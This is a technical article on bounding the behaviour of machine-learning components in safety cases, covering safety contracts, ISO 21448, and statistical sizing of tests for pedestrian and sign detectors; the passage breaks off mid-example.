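# Safety arguments that bound the behaviour of machine-learning components: performance-level, functional and insufficiency-based

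## What it means to bound the behaviour of a learned component

A learned component is one part of a larger system, and its behaviour comes from training on data. Most often it is a neural network for perception, such as one that locates pedestrians in images from a car's camera. Trains, aircraft and mobile robots carry similar components. These networks make mistakes, and nobody can list in advance every image they will get wrong. Engineers who want to use one where lives depend on it therefore argue that its errors stay within stated bounds under stated conditions, and that the rest of the system can cope with errors of that size and frequency. This claim is weaker than correctness, and there are several ways to argue for it using different evidence.

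### Safety cases and how engineers draw them

Engineers set out such an argument in a safety case, which is a type of assurance case concerned with safety. The British Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an assurance case as a "reasoned and compelling argument", supported by evidence, that a system will work as intended for a particular use and setting. A safety case has to show that a given system is acceptably safe in a given context. "Acceptably" means that some risk remains. The conclusion holds only in that context, so a safety case for a shuttle bus on a fenced campus does not justify running the same bus on a motorway.

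For an automated vehicle, much of the context is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its driving system is designed for, such as road types, weather and light. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a driving system meant only for freeways in daytime and good weather.

The argument is a hierarchy in which an overall claim rests on narrower claims, those may rest on even narrower ones, and the lowest claims rest on evidence such as test results. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, represents this hierarchy as a diagram with six kinds of element. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

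| Element | Shape | Content | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The detector finds pedestrians reliably enough for the emergency brake to work |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that links a claim to its sub-claims | Argue over each kind of detection error |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Results of the night-time tests |
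| Context | Box with rounded ends | Information that fixes the scope of a claim | Definition of the ODD |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement deliberately left without support | The camera lens is clean |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for a claim or strategy | Why this list of error kinds is the right one |

Arrows with solid heads run from a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to its context, assumptions and justifications. An assumption attached to a goal applies to the whole argument beneath that goal. If the argument assumes a clean lens and the lens is dirty, every claim below the assumption loses its support, however good the test results. No goal may support itself, directly or indirectly.

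SCSC states that drawing an argument in GSN does not prove it. The diagram does let a reviewer see which step to question. In SCSC's example, one protection system has a high safety integrity level (a grade of required reliability) and its backup has a lower one. SCSC notes that a reader could reasonably ask for proof that these levels suit the hazards.

### Training data in place of a specification

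For conventional software, the claims near the bottom of a safety case usually refer to a specification. Engineers write down what the program must do, derive tests from that specification, and check that the code meets it without doing anything harmful. A pedestrian detector has no such specification, because nobody can define in terms of pixel values what makes a patch of an image a pedestrian. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) observe in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* that this is what makes machine learning attractive, since training infers the function from examples without needing such a definition.

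According to the National Academies, the training data specify how the component should function, and this specification is always incomplete because no one can collect data for every possible input. For inputs that fall between the training examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an image between two training images should receive an answer between their labels. Some learning algorithms make that assumption hard to satisfy.

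More data reduces the errors but doesn't remove them. Some come from the signal, because a distant person in fog may leave too few usable pixels for any detector. The rest come from learning. Training sets have gaps, annotators misplace or forget the boxes that mark objects, and statistical learning improves accuracy on common cases by reducing it on rare ones. A model can also learn to rely on the wrong cue. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied mainly on background snow to identify bears. Such a system could do very well on test photographs from the same collection, because the bears in them would also appear against snow.

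Burton (2022) notes in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that established software methods remain useful for the programs that train and run the network. They are poorly suited to catching the limits of the trained network itself, which can run exactly as programmed, on sound hardware, and still overlook a person in the road.

### Harm from faults and harm without them

Road-vehicle engineering has separate standards for systems that malfunction and systems that work as built but still cause harm. ISO 26262 covers the first. It defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, whether these are random hardware failures or systematic ones such as software bugs. ISO 21448 covers the second. It defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from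 hazardous behaviour related to functional insufficiencies (ISO, 2022).

A functional insufficiency is either a gap in the specification or a limit in performance. A detector's specification has a gap if its developers never thought to include people in wheelchairs. If they did include them but the network often misses them at dusk, its performance is too limited. Neither does harm until circumstances expose it, and ISO 21448 calls these circumstances triggering conditions. *Automotive Industry Insights*, from the standards body ASAM, describes them as specific conditions of a driving scenario that initiate a system reaction that may lead to a hazardous event. Low sun behind a pedestrian in dark clothes could be one.

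An insufficiency often leads to harm only when more than one such coincidence occurs. ISO gives the example of a motorway assistance system with a camera that monitors the driver's attention. One triggering condition exposes a weakness in the sensing, and the car follows a wrong path. A second exposes a weakness in the driver-monitoring camera, which fails to detect that the driver is looking elsewhere. Harm requires both conditions and an inattentive driver. ISO calls the immediate result of a weakness inside a single component an "output insufficiency", which may cause hazardous behaviour alone or only in combination with others. If the camera network misses a pedestrian whom the radar detects, the miss is an output insufficiency but need not be a hazard. A safety argument about a component therefore always has to refer to the system around it.

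ISO assigns the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms, such as a network's failure to detect pedestrians at dusk, to ISO 21448. It grants that such insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, which ISO 26262 covers. However, the ISO 26262 series assumes that the intended functionality is safe and addresses deviations from it, and nobody has stated a learned component's intended function in enough detail to measure deviations against. ISO singles out machine learning as an area where such insufficiencies matter. The two standards complement each other. ISO 21448 excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers, along with cybersecurity threats, so an argument about a network's perception errors is only part of a vehicle's safety case.

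In ISO 21448, an acceptance criterion states the level of risk that counts as reasonable. It may be a number, such as an accident rate per kilometre derived from traffic statistics, or a comparison. For example, ISO suggests comparing an unwanted tug from a lane-keeping system with a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to control. The standard also defines a validation target, which is a value that developers can measure in testing and use to argue that the acceptance criterion is met.

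### The safety contract

The most demanding claim anyone could make about a learned component is that its output equals the correct output for every possible input. Burton and colleagues write this down only to replace it with something narrower, a safety contract. The contract has assumptions, which limit the inputs it covers, and guarantees, which limit what it demands of the outputs. In symbols:

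**For every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))**

Here M(i) is the output of the component M for the input i. A(i) is true when the input meets the assumptions about the environment and the rest of the system, for instance that it is daylight and the camera is working. G(i, M(i)) is true when the output is good enough for that input. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) gives locating hazardous objects to within 20 centimetres as an example of a possible guarantee. Other guarantees concern stability under small changes in the input, or how well the component's confidence scores match how often it is right. Burton suggests, for example, that about 80% of the detections it scores at 0.8 should be right.

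The contract places no requirement on the detector for inputs that break the assumptions. If it is night, A(i) is false and the implication holds whatever the detector does. A contract with very strict assumptions is therefore easy to fulfil but of little use. The contract also needs a separate argument that its assumptions hold when the vehicle is on the road.

One can hardly ever prove the contract for a realistic perception network. The set of possible images is far too large to test in full, and a mathematical proof would need a formal definition of "there is a pedestrian in this image", which nobody has. The National Academies report that formal methods can certify robustness to some restricted classes of small pixel changes, but that these methods do not scale to large networks. Better proof techniques would not help where the network still makes errors, because a statement about every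 input is false if it fails for a single one. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* concedes that residual errors will inevitably remain in realistic applications.

The weaker form of the contract tolerates some failures and limits how often they occur:

**P( G(i, M(i)) | A(i) ) ≥ AC, for inputs i distributed as in the ODD**

The left side is the share of inputs meeting the assumptions for which the guarantee holds, with each input weighted by how often it occurs within the ODD. That share must reach AC, the acceptance criterion, which here is a minimum probability rather than ISO's accidents per kilometre. To convert ISO's figure into AC, engineers need to estimate how often a pedestrian comes within range per kilometre of driving and how often a failed detection ends in a collision, and any error in those estimates carries over into AC.

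Most of the difficulty in bounding a failure rate comes from weighting inputs by how often they occur. Burton writes that nobody can perfectly characterise the distribution of inputs for a system as complex as automated driving. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector fails on 1 in 10,000 ordinary daylight inputs and on 1 in 100 inputs with low sun behind the pedestrian. In a town where low sun accounts for 1% of inputs, the overall failure rate is about 2 in 10,000. In a town where it accounts for 5%, the rate is about 6 in 10,000. If the acceptance criterion is a success rate of 0.9995, the same network passes in the first town and fails in the second. A test set with equal numbers of both kinds of input would give about 50 in 10,000, far above the rate in either town.

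Engineers estimate the probability of failure from a sample of inputs that meet the assumptions, dividing the number on which the guarantee fails by the size of the sample. Burton calls the result the measured failure rate, λ, and the working condition becomes that 1 − λ exceeds AC. The calculation gives every input equal weight, so λ is a sound estimate only if the sample is representative of the ODD. Stricter targets also require larger samples. Even a large, representative sample may lack a triggering condition that nobody has thought of. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* connects the probabilistic contract with the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between decisions under risk, where the probabilities are known, and decisions under uncertainty, where they are not. The formula applies to decisions under risk, but an engineer who has a finite test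 set for a system used on open roads is at least partly deciding under uncertainty, and must therefore also argue that the sample is representative.

### Burton's pedestrian detector

Burton applies these ideas to a pedestrian detector for automated driving, which serves as a running example here. Its acceptance criterion is that, in any sequence of N images, it correctly detects each pedestrian within the critical range, with a true-detection rate and vertical and horizontal accuracy sufficient to avoid collisions. Any violation of this criterion counts as a failure. Burton leaves N, the critical range and the tolerances open because they depend on the vehicle and where it drives.

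Burton's criterion differs from the scores that machine-learning researchers usually report. Suppose a detector finds 99% of all the pedestrians in a set of video frames. It may be missing everybody in one frame out of a hundred, which a car could easily tolerate, or it may be missing the same one person in a hundred in every frame until the car hits them. The score is the same in both cases, but the criterion distinguishes them because it applies to each pedestrian and to sequences of images. The contract's input i is therefore better understood as a short stretch of video than as a single picture.

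The value of N depends on what the rest of the car does with the detections. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a similar case, in which a car has stopped in the road ahead. A tracker retains objects that the detector has already found and loses one only after nine consecutive misses. By the paper's calculation, five further misses lead to a crash. In this design, isolated misses therefore do little harm, but long runs of them are dangerous. Successive images of the same scene look much alike, and whatever hid the object in one probably hides it in the next, so misses are not independent. If they were, even a detector that missed one image in ten would miss fourteen in a row only once in a hundred trillion tries.

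"Correctly detects" must also be defined in numbers before the detector can be tested. For this kind of detector, Burton and colleagues list requirements that specify the width and height in pixels of the pedestrians it must recognise, the share of the body that may be hidden, the permitted rates of missed and false detections per frame, and the permitted deviation in pixels between the reported and true positions. Their paper uses placeholders for all of these values, and choosing them is itself a safety decision. If the minimum pedestrian size is set too large, the detector can meet its requirement and still detect a child too late.

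### Three ways to support the contract

A performance-level argument addresses the probabilistic contract directly. It uses statistical evidence to claim, with a stated level of confidence, that the component's failure rate is below a numerical target. For Burton's detector, engineers would collect many encounters with pedestrians, count those in which the detector failed to find the person within N images, and calculate from the count how high the true failure rate could plausibly be. They can do this without knowing how the network works, but for that reason the result applies only to inputs that resemble those in the test set and occur in the same proportions.

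A functional argument claims that the component satisfies safety requirements derived from the hazards of the system it serves. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues) starts from a hazard, such as a self-driving car that fails to stop for somebody at a crossing. Engineers work back from the hazard to what the car must do, and then to what the detector must deliver in terms of size, distance, position and so on. They then show by test or, where possible, by proof that the detector meets each requirement. The derived requirements are the contract's guarantees G, and the conditions attached to them are its assumptions A. The best-known procedure of this type is AMLAS, a University of York method set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues,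 2021) and updated in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025). The argument depends on a complete derivation, because a detector may satisfy every requirement on the list while the list leaves out something that matters.

An insufficiency-based argument claims that engineers have identified the component's kinds of weakness and their causes, and have reduced or contained them. Engineers look for inputs that meet the contract's assumptions but violate its guarantee. In *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (2017), Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann built an assurance case around functional insufficiencies in neural networks for perception. Burton later added a causal model of how such weaknesses turn into failures. If a detector misses some pedestrians because the training data contained too few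 people like them, the engineers might rebalance the data to reduce the weakness and compare the camera's output with radar during driving to contain it. Unlike a failure rate, the argument explains why failures happen, but it does not cover kinds of weakness that nobody has found.

The names of the three styles are descriptive labels, and authors use others. Burton sorts the evidence into four categories (direct measurement of the failure rate, evaluation of the model's insufficiencies, measures during operation and measures during design) and expects a convincing safety case to combine them. Si, in *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning*, uses "functional reliability" for a reliability measure tied to a particular function, again with pedestrian detection as the example. Despite the name, a reliability figure would be evidence for a performance-level argument.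 The word "functional" also has different meanings in related terms. Functional safety concerns faults, a functional insufficiency is a weakness that exists without any fault, and a functional argument concerns requirements.

"Performance Level", with capitals, already has a meaning in machinery safety. ISO 13849 grades the safety-related parts of control systems, such as the circuit that stops a press when someone opens its guard, from Performance Level a (lowest) to e (highest). A performance-level argument about a pedestrian detector assigns no such grade, and a component does not reach Performance Level d or e just because its measured failure rate is low.

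## Evidence from statistical tests: performance-level arguments

The conclusion of a performance-level argument is that, with confidence c, a given dangerous error occurs in no more than a fraction p of cases within the stated scope of use. The scope is the ODD plus the contract's assumptions. For Burton's pedestrian detector, each encounter with a pedestrian is one case, so a p of 0.001 allows one failed encounter in a thousand.

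The confidence level describes the test, not the detector. At 95%, a detector whose true failure rate is above p has at most a 5% chance of passing. A detector that has passed isn't necessarily 95% likely to be good enough, because if a company submits only bad detectors, every one that passes is bad.

To reach the claim, engineers choose a criterion for acceptable risk, convert it into a target failure rate for the component, draw a sample of test cases that represents the scope of use, and calculate an upper bound on the true failure rate from the results. The claim holds if the bound is no higher than the target.

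### Where the target comes from

ISO 21448 lists several principles from which developers may derive an acceptable level of risk. Minimum endogenous mortality requires that a new technical system not significantly increase the risk of death that people already face. The French principle *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good") requires a new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. A positive risk balance requires the technology to prevent more harm than it causes. For automated driving, the usual comparison is with human drivers, so an automated car may do slightly worse than a person in some situations if it does better overall. The University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* (2020) traces this comparison to an ethics report that the German transport ministry commissioned in 2016.

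These principles can give different answers for the same product. The "at least as good" principle requires a predecessor, and the University of York notes that one could call automated driving a fundamentally new technology instead of a replacement for the driver. Developers would then have no predecessor to compare it with and would have to use another principle.

"As low as reasonably practicable" obliges developers to keep reducing risk until the cost of a further reduction would be disproportionate to its benefit. That point depends on the techniques available and what they cost, so the criterion sets no fixed failure rate. A cheaper way to train detectors, for example, can make last year's failure rate unacceptable even though the danger to the public is the same. A feasibility study can estimate the lowest reasonably practicable rate for one product at one time, but that rate may still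 be too high for the use in question, because the best detector anyone could reasonably build may miss too many pedestrians. A performance-level argument therefore takes its target from a criterion with a fixed limit, and the duty to reduce risk further enters the safety case separately.

The next step is to express the criterion as something that can be counted in a test. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how ISO 21448 does this for an automatic emergency brake that sometimes brakes for no reason. The benchmark is the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Dividing the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of such collisions in that year gives the average distance between them, and developers may apply a safety factor to make the criterion stricter.

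That criterion limits collisions, whereas most needless braking harms nobody. Developers can allow for this by dividing:

**acceptable rate of needless braking = acceptable rate of harm ÷ (E × C × S)**

E is the share of needless brakings that happen where they could do harm, such as with another car close behind. C is the share of those that nobody manages to control, and S is the share of these uncontrolled cases that end in harm of the relevant severity. Suppose, with invented figures, that the acceptable rate is one harmful collision in 10 million kilometres and that E, C and S are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. The brake may then act needlessly once in 50,000 kilometres, a rate 200 times higher and correspondingly easier to test. The calculation is weakest in its three shares, which, as Betschinske and colleagues point out, have no confidence levels. If one of them is twice as large as assumed, the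 permitted rate is twice what it should be.

### From an aircraft to its sign detector

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives a target for a neural network from a target for the whole aircraft. The example is an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, a network checks each image for No Entry signs, and the system alerts the crew when the aircraft approaches a restricted area. The pilot remains the main safeguard and the alert is a backup, so the safety assessment grades a faulty alert as a minor failure. US aviation guidance allows minor failures a probability of up to 1 in 1,000 per flight hour.

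A fault tree, which traces a system failure back to combinations of component failures, divides this allowance among the parts. It allots 4 in 10,000 per flight to missed signs. An aircraft passes two such signs on an average flight, so Pai halves the figure to 2 in 10,000 per sign.

This target is still set per sign, but the network processes single images. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, a pilot who reacts in three seconds and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 66 metres to stop. The system has to detect signs from 85 metres away, which leaves a little over a second, in which the network processes 12 images. A simple rule applied to the network's output confirms a sign if at least 6 of the 12 images contain a detection, so the system misses a sign when the network misses it in 7 or more images.

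Pai then treats each image as an independent trial with the same probability of a miss, m. The number of misses in 12 images follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of missing the sign is

**P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · mⁱ · (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12**

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result is 2 in 10,000 when m is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, and at that value the formula gives about 5 in 100,000.

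| Level | Quantity | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft system | Faulty alert | At most 1 in 1,000 per flight hour |
| Learned component, including the confirmation rule | Sign present but not confirmed | Below 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation |
| Confirmation rule | Detections needed in 12 images | 6 |
| Network | True miss rate per image | At most 0.124 |
| Network | Miss rate per image in testing | At most 0.1 |
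| Network | Recall in testing (share of images with a sign in which the network finds it) | At least 0.9 |

The component needs a recall of only 90% to meet a demanding target because the calculation assumes that misses are independent. But misses tend to come in runs, as with pedestrians in video, and the network may miss a faded or half-hidden sign in all 12 images. Suppose that a network never detects one sign in a hundred and detects all the others in every image. Its recall is 99%, well above the requirement, but the system misses 1 sign in 100, fifty times as many as the target allows.

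Pai concedes that the images are not independent, but argues that the binomial model is used only to set the requirements and that engineers must check the finished component on realistic, correlated sequences. This defence works if they check the target of 2 in 10,000 on whole approaches to signs. Measuring recall on single images cannot replace that check. Pai also leaves out false alarms and confusion with other signs, and acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

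Pai sizes the test set with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over independent samples is likely to stray from the true value, whatever the distribution of the data. It requires at least ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) samples for the measured rate to lie within ε of the true rate with probability 1 − δ. Pai chooses ε = 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ = 0.001, which gives 26,393 independent images. On such a set, a network whose true miss rate is above 0.112 has at most a 0.1% chance of a measured rate of 0.1 or less. Twelve images from one approach count as far fewer than twelve independent ones, so the number of approaches needed is much closer to 26,393 than to a twelfth of it.

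### How many cases without a failure

The smallest test that can support a performance-level claim is one in which nothing goes wrong. Its size follows from a short calculation. If the true failure rate is exactly p, a single case succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n independent cases all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A detector at the limit should have at most a 1 − c chance of such a run:

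**(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − c**

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

**n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)**

A detector with a failure rate above p is even less likely to get through n cases without a failure, so the bound covers it too. For p = 0.001 and 95% confidence, the formula gives 2,995 cases. For small p, the number of cases needed at this confidence level is close to 3/p, so a target a thousand times lower takes about a thousand times as many cases. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more cases.

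| Target failure rate p | No failures, 95% confidence | No failures, 99% confidence | One failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 460 | 470 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4,700 |
| 0.0002 (Pai's target for missed signs) | 15,000 | 23,000 | 24,000 |
| 0.000001 | 3 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million |

Engineers who wanted to check Pai's target directly would thus need about 15,000 independent approaches to signs without a single missed one.

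These are minimum sizes, and a detector that only just meets the target will almost certainly fail. With p = 0.001 and 2,995 cases, a detector whose true failure rate is half the limit passes about 22% of the time, and one whose rate is a tenth of the limit passes about 74% of the time. A developer who wants a 95% chance of passing needs a detector with a failure rate nearly sixty times lower than the limit. Planning a larger test that tolerates some failures makes the outcome depend less on luck.

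Engineers have to fix the number of permitted failures before the test begins. Suppose they plan for 2,995 cases with no failures, see one failure, and decide to continue to about 4,700 cases, where one failure would have been allowed. Under either plan alone, a detector whose failure rate is at the limit has a 5% chance of passing, but under the two together it has about a 7.6% chance. Betschinske and colleagues describe sequential tests, which let engineers look at the results as they arrive and still control the chance of passing a bad detector. Such tests help most when failures occur. At 99% confidence, they need fewer cases than the failure-free test only if developers accept a more than 92% chance of rejecting a system as good as the one they hope to show they have.

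Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with a prior belief about the failure rate, can also reduce the amount of testing required. A uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally plausible, leaves the requirement at about 3/p. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, lowers it to about 1.9/p because it gives more weight to rates near zero. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the uniform prior until there is an accepted way to turn earlier experience into a prior, since even a small software change can alter a system's behaviour.

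The formula determines how many cases to draw but not which ones. Drawing them at random from real use is the simplest way to make them representative, but most of the cases drawn will be easy. Importance sampling draws more of the difficult cases and then corrects the estimate for their overrepresentation. In the low-sun example, a test set with equal numbers of ordinary and low-sun inputs gave a misleading 50 failures in 10,000. If engineers know that low sun makes up 1% of real inputs, they can weight the ordinary and low-sun results by 99% and 1% respectively and recover the true figure of about 2 in 10,000. The test set also provides far more information about the dangerous condition than a random sample of the same size would.

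Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* (2026) describes a related framework for whole vehicles. It samples strategically from a large database of human driving, so that a relatively small set of test cases reflects both everyday traffic and rare, safety-critical events. Any such method depends on knowing how common each condition is. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had applied importance sampling to test routes on public roads, where layout, weather and traffic combine in many ways. Wrong weights, unrepresentative samples and mislabelled images also undermine the result, and the confidence level does not reflect these errors.

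### Test distances on the road

For a vehicle in continuous use, engineers usually count distance instead of cases. If failures occur independently and at a constant average rate, a failure-free test has to cover −ln(1 − c) times the required mean distance between failures, where c is the confidence level. At 95% confidence that factor is again about 3. ISO 21448 prescribes no confidence level. According to Betschinske and colleagues, its worked example uses 67%, which lowers the factor to about 1.1 and means that a system with a failure rate exactly at the limit would pass the test one time in three.

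*Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers* (Jäger, Krolo and Jäger, 2025) applies the method to driverless cars in San Francisco. Its benchmark comes from ride-hail drivers who covered 5.6 million miles there between 2016 and 2018, on roads with speed limits of up to 35 miles per hour, and had one crash every 15,414 miles. Because one party is usually mainly responsible for a collision, the paper doubles this to 30,829 miles per crash that a driver mainly caused. To support the same figure at 95% confidence, driverless cars would have to cover 92,355 miles on the same roads without causing a crash. For crashes with a meaningful risk of injury, the human benchmark is 170,054 miles and the required distance is about 510,000 miles.

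Waymo's driverless cars had by then driven 1.24 million miles in the city, with 21 crashes. Jäger and colleagues judged from the collision reports that the Waymo car was at fault in five, and that at most two of those five carried a meaningful risk of injury. They conclude that the cars were at least as reliable as the human drivers. Their statistical formula also works when failures have occurred, and with five crashes it supports a distance of about 118,000 miles between crashes, far above the benchmark.

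The comparison for serious crashes is much closer. Two serious crashes in 1.24 million miles support a claim of at least about 197,000 miles between crashes, against 170,054 for the human drivers. If a third crash had been classed as serious, the figure would have dropped to about 160,000 and the cars would have failed. According to the paper, the reports often lacked details such as speed, so this result depends on the interpretation of a handful of short descriptions. The calculation also treats the human rate as exact, although it comes from only 66 serious crashes.

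### Near-collisions as additional data

In a failure-free test, a drive with many near-collisions counts as equally good evidence as a drive with none. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that models unusually large or small values, makes use of the difference. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of water levels. In road testing, it can similarly be used to estimate the frequency of collisions from data on near-collisions.

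The method needs a measure of how close a situation came to a collision, as *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* points out. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* uses the Brake Threat Number, which compares the braking a car needs to avoid a collision with the braking it can produce. At a value of 1, braking at full force is only just enough. Engineers choose a high threshold below 1, collect all the situations that exceed it, and fit a curve to how quickly they become rarer above the threshold. The usual curve is the generalised Pareto distribution, which leads to

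**collision rate = r · (1 + ξ(1 − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)**

Here u is the threshold, r is how often per kilometre the measure exceeds u, σ describes how far the values typically spread above u, and ξ describes the shape of the tail. A larger ξ means more extreme events. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes r · e^(−(1 − u)/σ).

As an invented example, suppose that cars exceed a threshold of 0.5 once in 100 kilometres and that σ is 0.05. If ξ is zero, the estimate is one collision in about 2.2 million kilometres. If ξ is 0.1, it is one in about 100,000 kilometres. If ξ is −0.1, the curve ends at 1 and collisions have zero probability under the model. A test of 10,000 kilometres would supply about 100 such situations, which gives a standard error for ξ of about 0.1. The method does reduce the test distance needed, but a short test can leave a very wide range of plausible collision rates, so a single best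 estimate is of little use without its confidence interval.

Researchers have tried the method on real driving data. *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (2017) set out to check its estimates against a field test of 250,000 kilometres. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation* applies the method to field data from Volvo cars, choosing the threshold by weighing several criteria, and obtains average times between failures with confidence intervals. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed work on ordinary driving data and found estimates that agreed with traffic statistics and needed much less driving than the failure-free test. They also found that accuracy depended heavily on the measure of closeness and other choices in the analysis. *A Novel Approach for the Safety Validation of Emergency Intervention Functions* (2024) extends the idea to systems such as emergency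 brakes, whose accepted rate of hazardous behaviour is usually so low that direct observation takes a very large amount of data.

The largest added assumption is that collisions are more extreme versions of the near-collisions in the data. This is plausible for a driver who sometimes brakes late, because slightly late braking is common and very late braking is rare. It is less plausible for a detector that either finds a pedestrian or misses them completely. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the car doesn't brake at all, and milder incidents may not have come first. If the measure of closeness uses the same detector's output, it will also show no threat when the threat is greatest. An independent sensor can correct that measurement, but the collisions may still not be extreme versions of the near-collisions.

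### Targets too low to test

Some targets are impractical to demonstrate even with such methods. If the benchmark were one fatal crash in 100 million miles, demonstrating it with 95% confidence would take 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A thousand cars that each drove 100 miles a day would need about eight years to cover that distance. The University of York estimates that showing a system matches an average driver would take hundreds of millions or even billions of kilometres, and adds that developers would have to repeat the tests after every change to the system. A company that retrained its perception network twice a year would have to restart the tests each time before it could finish them.

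Replaying recorded sensor data through the new software partly addresses this objection, and Betschinske and colleagues call it common industry practice. It avoids a new round of driving when only the software has changed. Developers still need new recordings if they change the camera or its position, because the images will be different.

Redundancy can reduce the required testing even more. Suppose that a car fails to notice a pedestrian only if its camera and its radar both miss them, and that the target is at most one such failure per million encounters. If the two sensors fail independently, each can miss up to one pedestrian in a thousand. Showing with 95% confidence that the pair meets the target then takes about 3,700 failure-free encounters per sensor, instead of 3 million for the two tested together. But testing the sensors separately cannot establish that they fail independently.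 If heavy spray blinds both in just one encounter in 100,000, the true rate of joint failure is eleven times the target, and neither small test is likely to include such an encounter. The argument therefore depends on understanding what causes the failures, not just counting them. Burton makes a similar point from the statistical side, that a lower target requires a more exact estimate, and that confidence in the estimate depends on knowing the causes, types and distribution of the errors.

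Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the amount of road testing. They found that all ten had substantial shortcomings and that none could replace road testing entirely.

An average failure rate can hide a problem even when the target is achievable. The University of York gives the example of an automated car that is more likely to misclassify highway construction workers, and therefore to hit them. Such workers are absent from most kilometres of motorway, so the overall failure rate might barely change, but neither a court nor the public would be likely to accept the result. Engineers can make a separate claim for construction workers, but a target of one miss in a thousand requires about 3,000 independent encounters with them, which would take a very long time to collect in ordinary driving.

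A performance-level argument makes a claim that tests can refute, often with little data. Suppose a developer claims one failure in a million encounters, and a test of 10,000 encounters produces two. If the claim were true, a result at least that bad would occur in only about one such test in 20,000, so a reviewer can reject the claim without knowing anything about the network. If the same test produces no failures, it supports an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate at 95% confidence. That is 300 times the claimed rate, and because both figures are in the same unit, reviewers can see how much of the claim still has to rest on other evidence.

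## How far a measured failure rate can be trusted

A confidence level accounts only for the possibility that a random sample contains too many easy cases by chance. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, that they occur in the same proportions as in real use, that their labels are correct, and that the metric counts the errors that lead to harm. It also assumes that the sample includes the conditions where failures are concentrated. If any of these assumptions is false, a larger test may only make engineers more confident in a wrong failure rate.

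### What the calculation assumes

Images from one drive are not independent. A standard correction divides the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per drive and ρ is the correlation between results within a drive. With 400 drives of 100 images each and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 40,000 images count as about 3,700 independent ones.

An operational profile gives the probability of each kind of input occurring in real use. The detector in the low-sun example passed in one town and failed in the other because the towns' profiles differed. A profile can also change over time, such as when a school opens on a shuttle bus's route.

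Wrong labels can hide failures. Suppose 10,000 pedestrians appear in the test images and the detector misses 100 of them. If the annotators also overlooked 50 of those 100, perhaps because the pedestrians wore dark clothes at night, the test records 50 misses among 9,950 pedestrians. The measured failure rate is about half the true one. Images that are hard for a network are often hard for people too, so there is no reason to expect labelling errors to cancel out.

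The choice of metric also matters, because accuracy weights all mistakes equally. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a traffic-light classifier. Labelling a red light green is dangerous, while the opposite mistake mostly affects performance. Two classifiers with 99% accuracy can differ greatly in how often they label a red light green.

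Failures also cluster in particular situations. If a detector misses people who carry umbrellas, a test recorded in a dry month will contain almost none of these failures, however many images it has. Even a representative sample gives only an average across situations, which is a reason to estimate performance separately for each one.

### Weighting local error rates by use

Dong and colleagues built a reliability model for classifiers that makes several of these assumptions explicit. It estimates λ, the probability that the classifier misclassifies the next random input, by combining the operational profile with tests of the small region around each input. They test these regions because a change too small for a person to notice can alter a network's answer. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example.

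The demonstration uses a challenge from Siemens Mobility in which each input is a point in a square whose two coordinates range from 0 to 1. The first step is to divide the square into cells so small that all points in a cell should have the same true label. In the collected data, the separation between points with different labels was 0.004013. Cells with sides of 0.004 are slightly smaller than that, and 62,500 of them (250 × 250) fill the square.

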